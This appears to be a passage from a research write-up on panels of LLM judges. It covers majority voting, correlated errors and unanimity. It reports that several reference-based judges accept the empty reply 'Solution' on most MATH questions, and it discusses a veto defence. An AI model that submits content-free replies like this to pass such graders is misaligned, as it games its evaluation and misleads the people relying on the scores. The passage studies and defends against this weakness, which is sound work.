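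The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets and a test of choosing the better response, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Finding the best judge requires human labels, but a developer needs those for validation anyway. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

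Unanimity was also weak evidence that a label was correct. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli estimates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent.

Many of these items were ambiguous by design, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators rejected. But on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli did not test judges that compare an answer with a reference. Such judges' errors on ordinary responses may be less correlated, because the task leaves less room for interpretation.

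Some reference-based judges fail together on content-free replies. On MATH, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B each accepted the reply "Solution" for 87% to 89% of the questions. No matter how their errors overlap, at least two of the three must have accepted it on at least 82% of the questions, so a majority vote would have too. Even a rule requiring all three to agree would have accepted it on at least 64%.

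A panel protects against these replies if one member reliably rejects them and has a veto. Master-RM-7B rejected "Solution" on all of the MATH questions, so adding it under a unanimous rule would have brought the panel's acceptance rate for that reply to zero. A unanimous rule also produces more false negatives, since any member can reject a correct answer. If three judges each reject 5% of correct responses and never the same ones, the panel rejects 15%.
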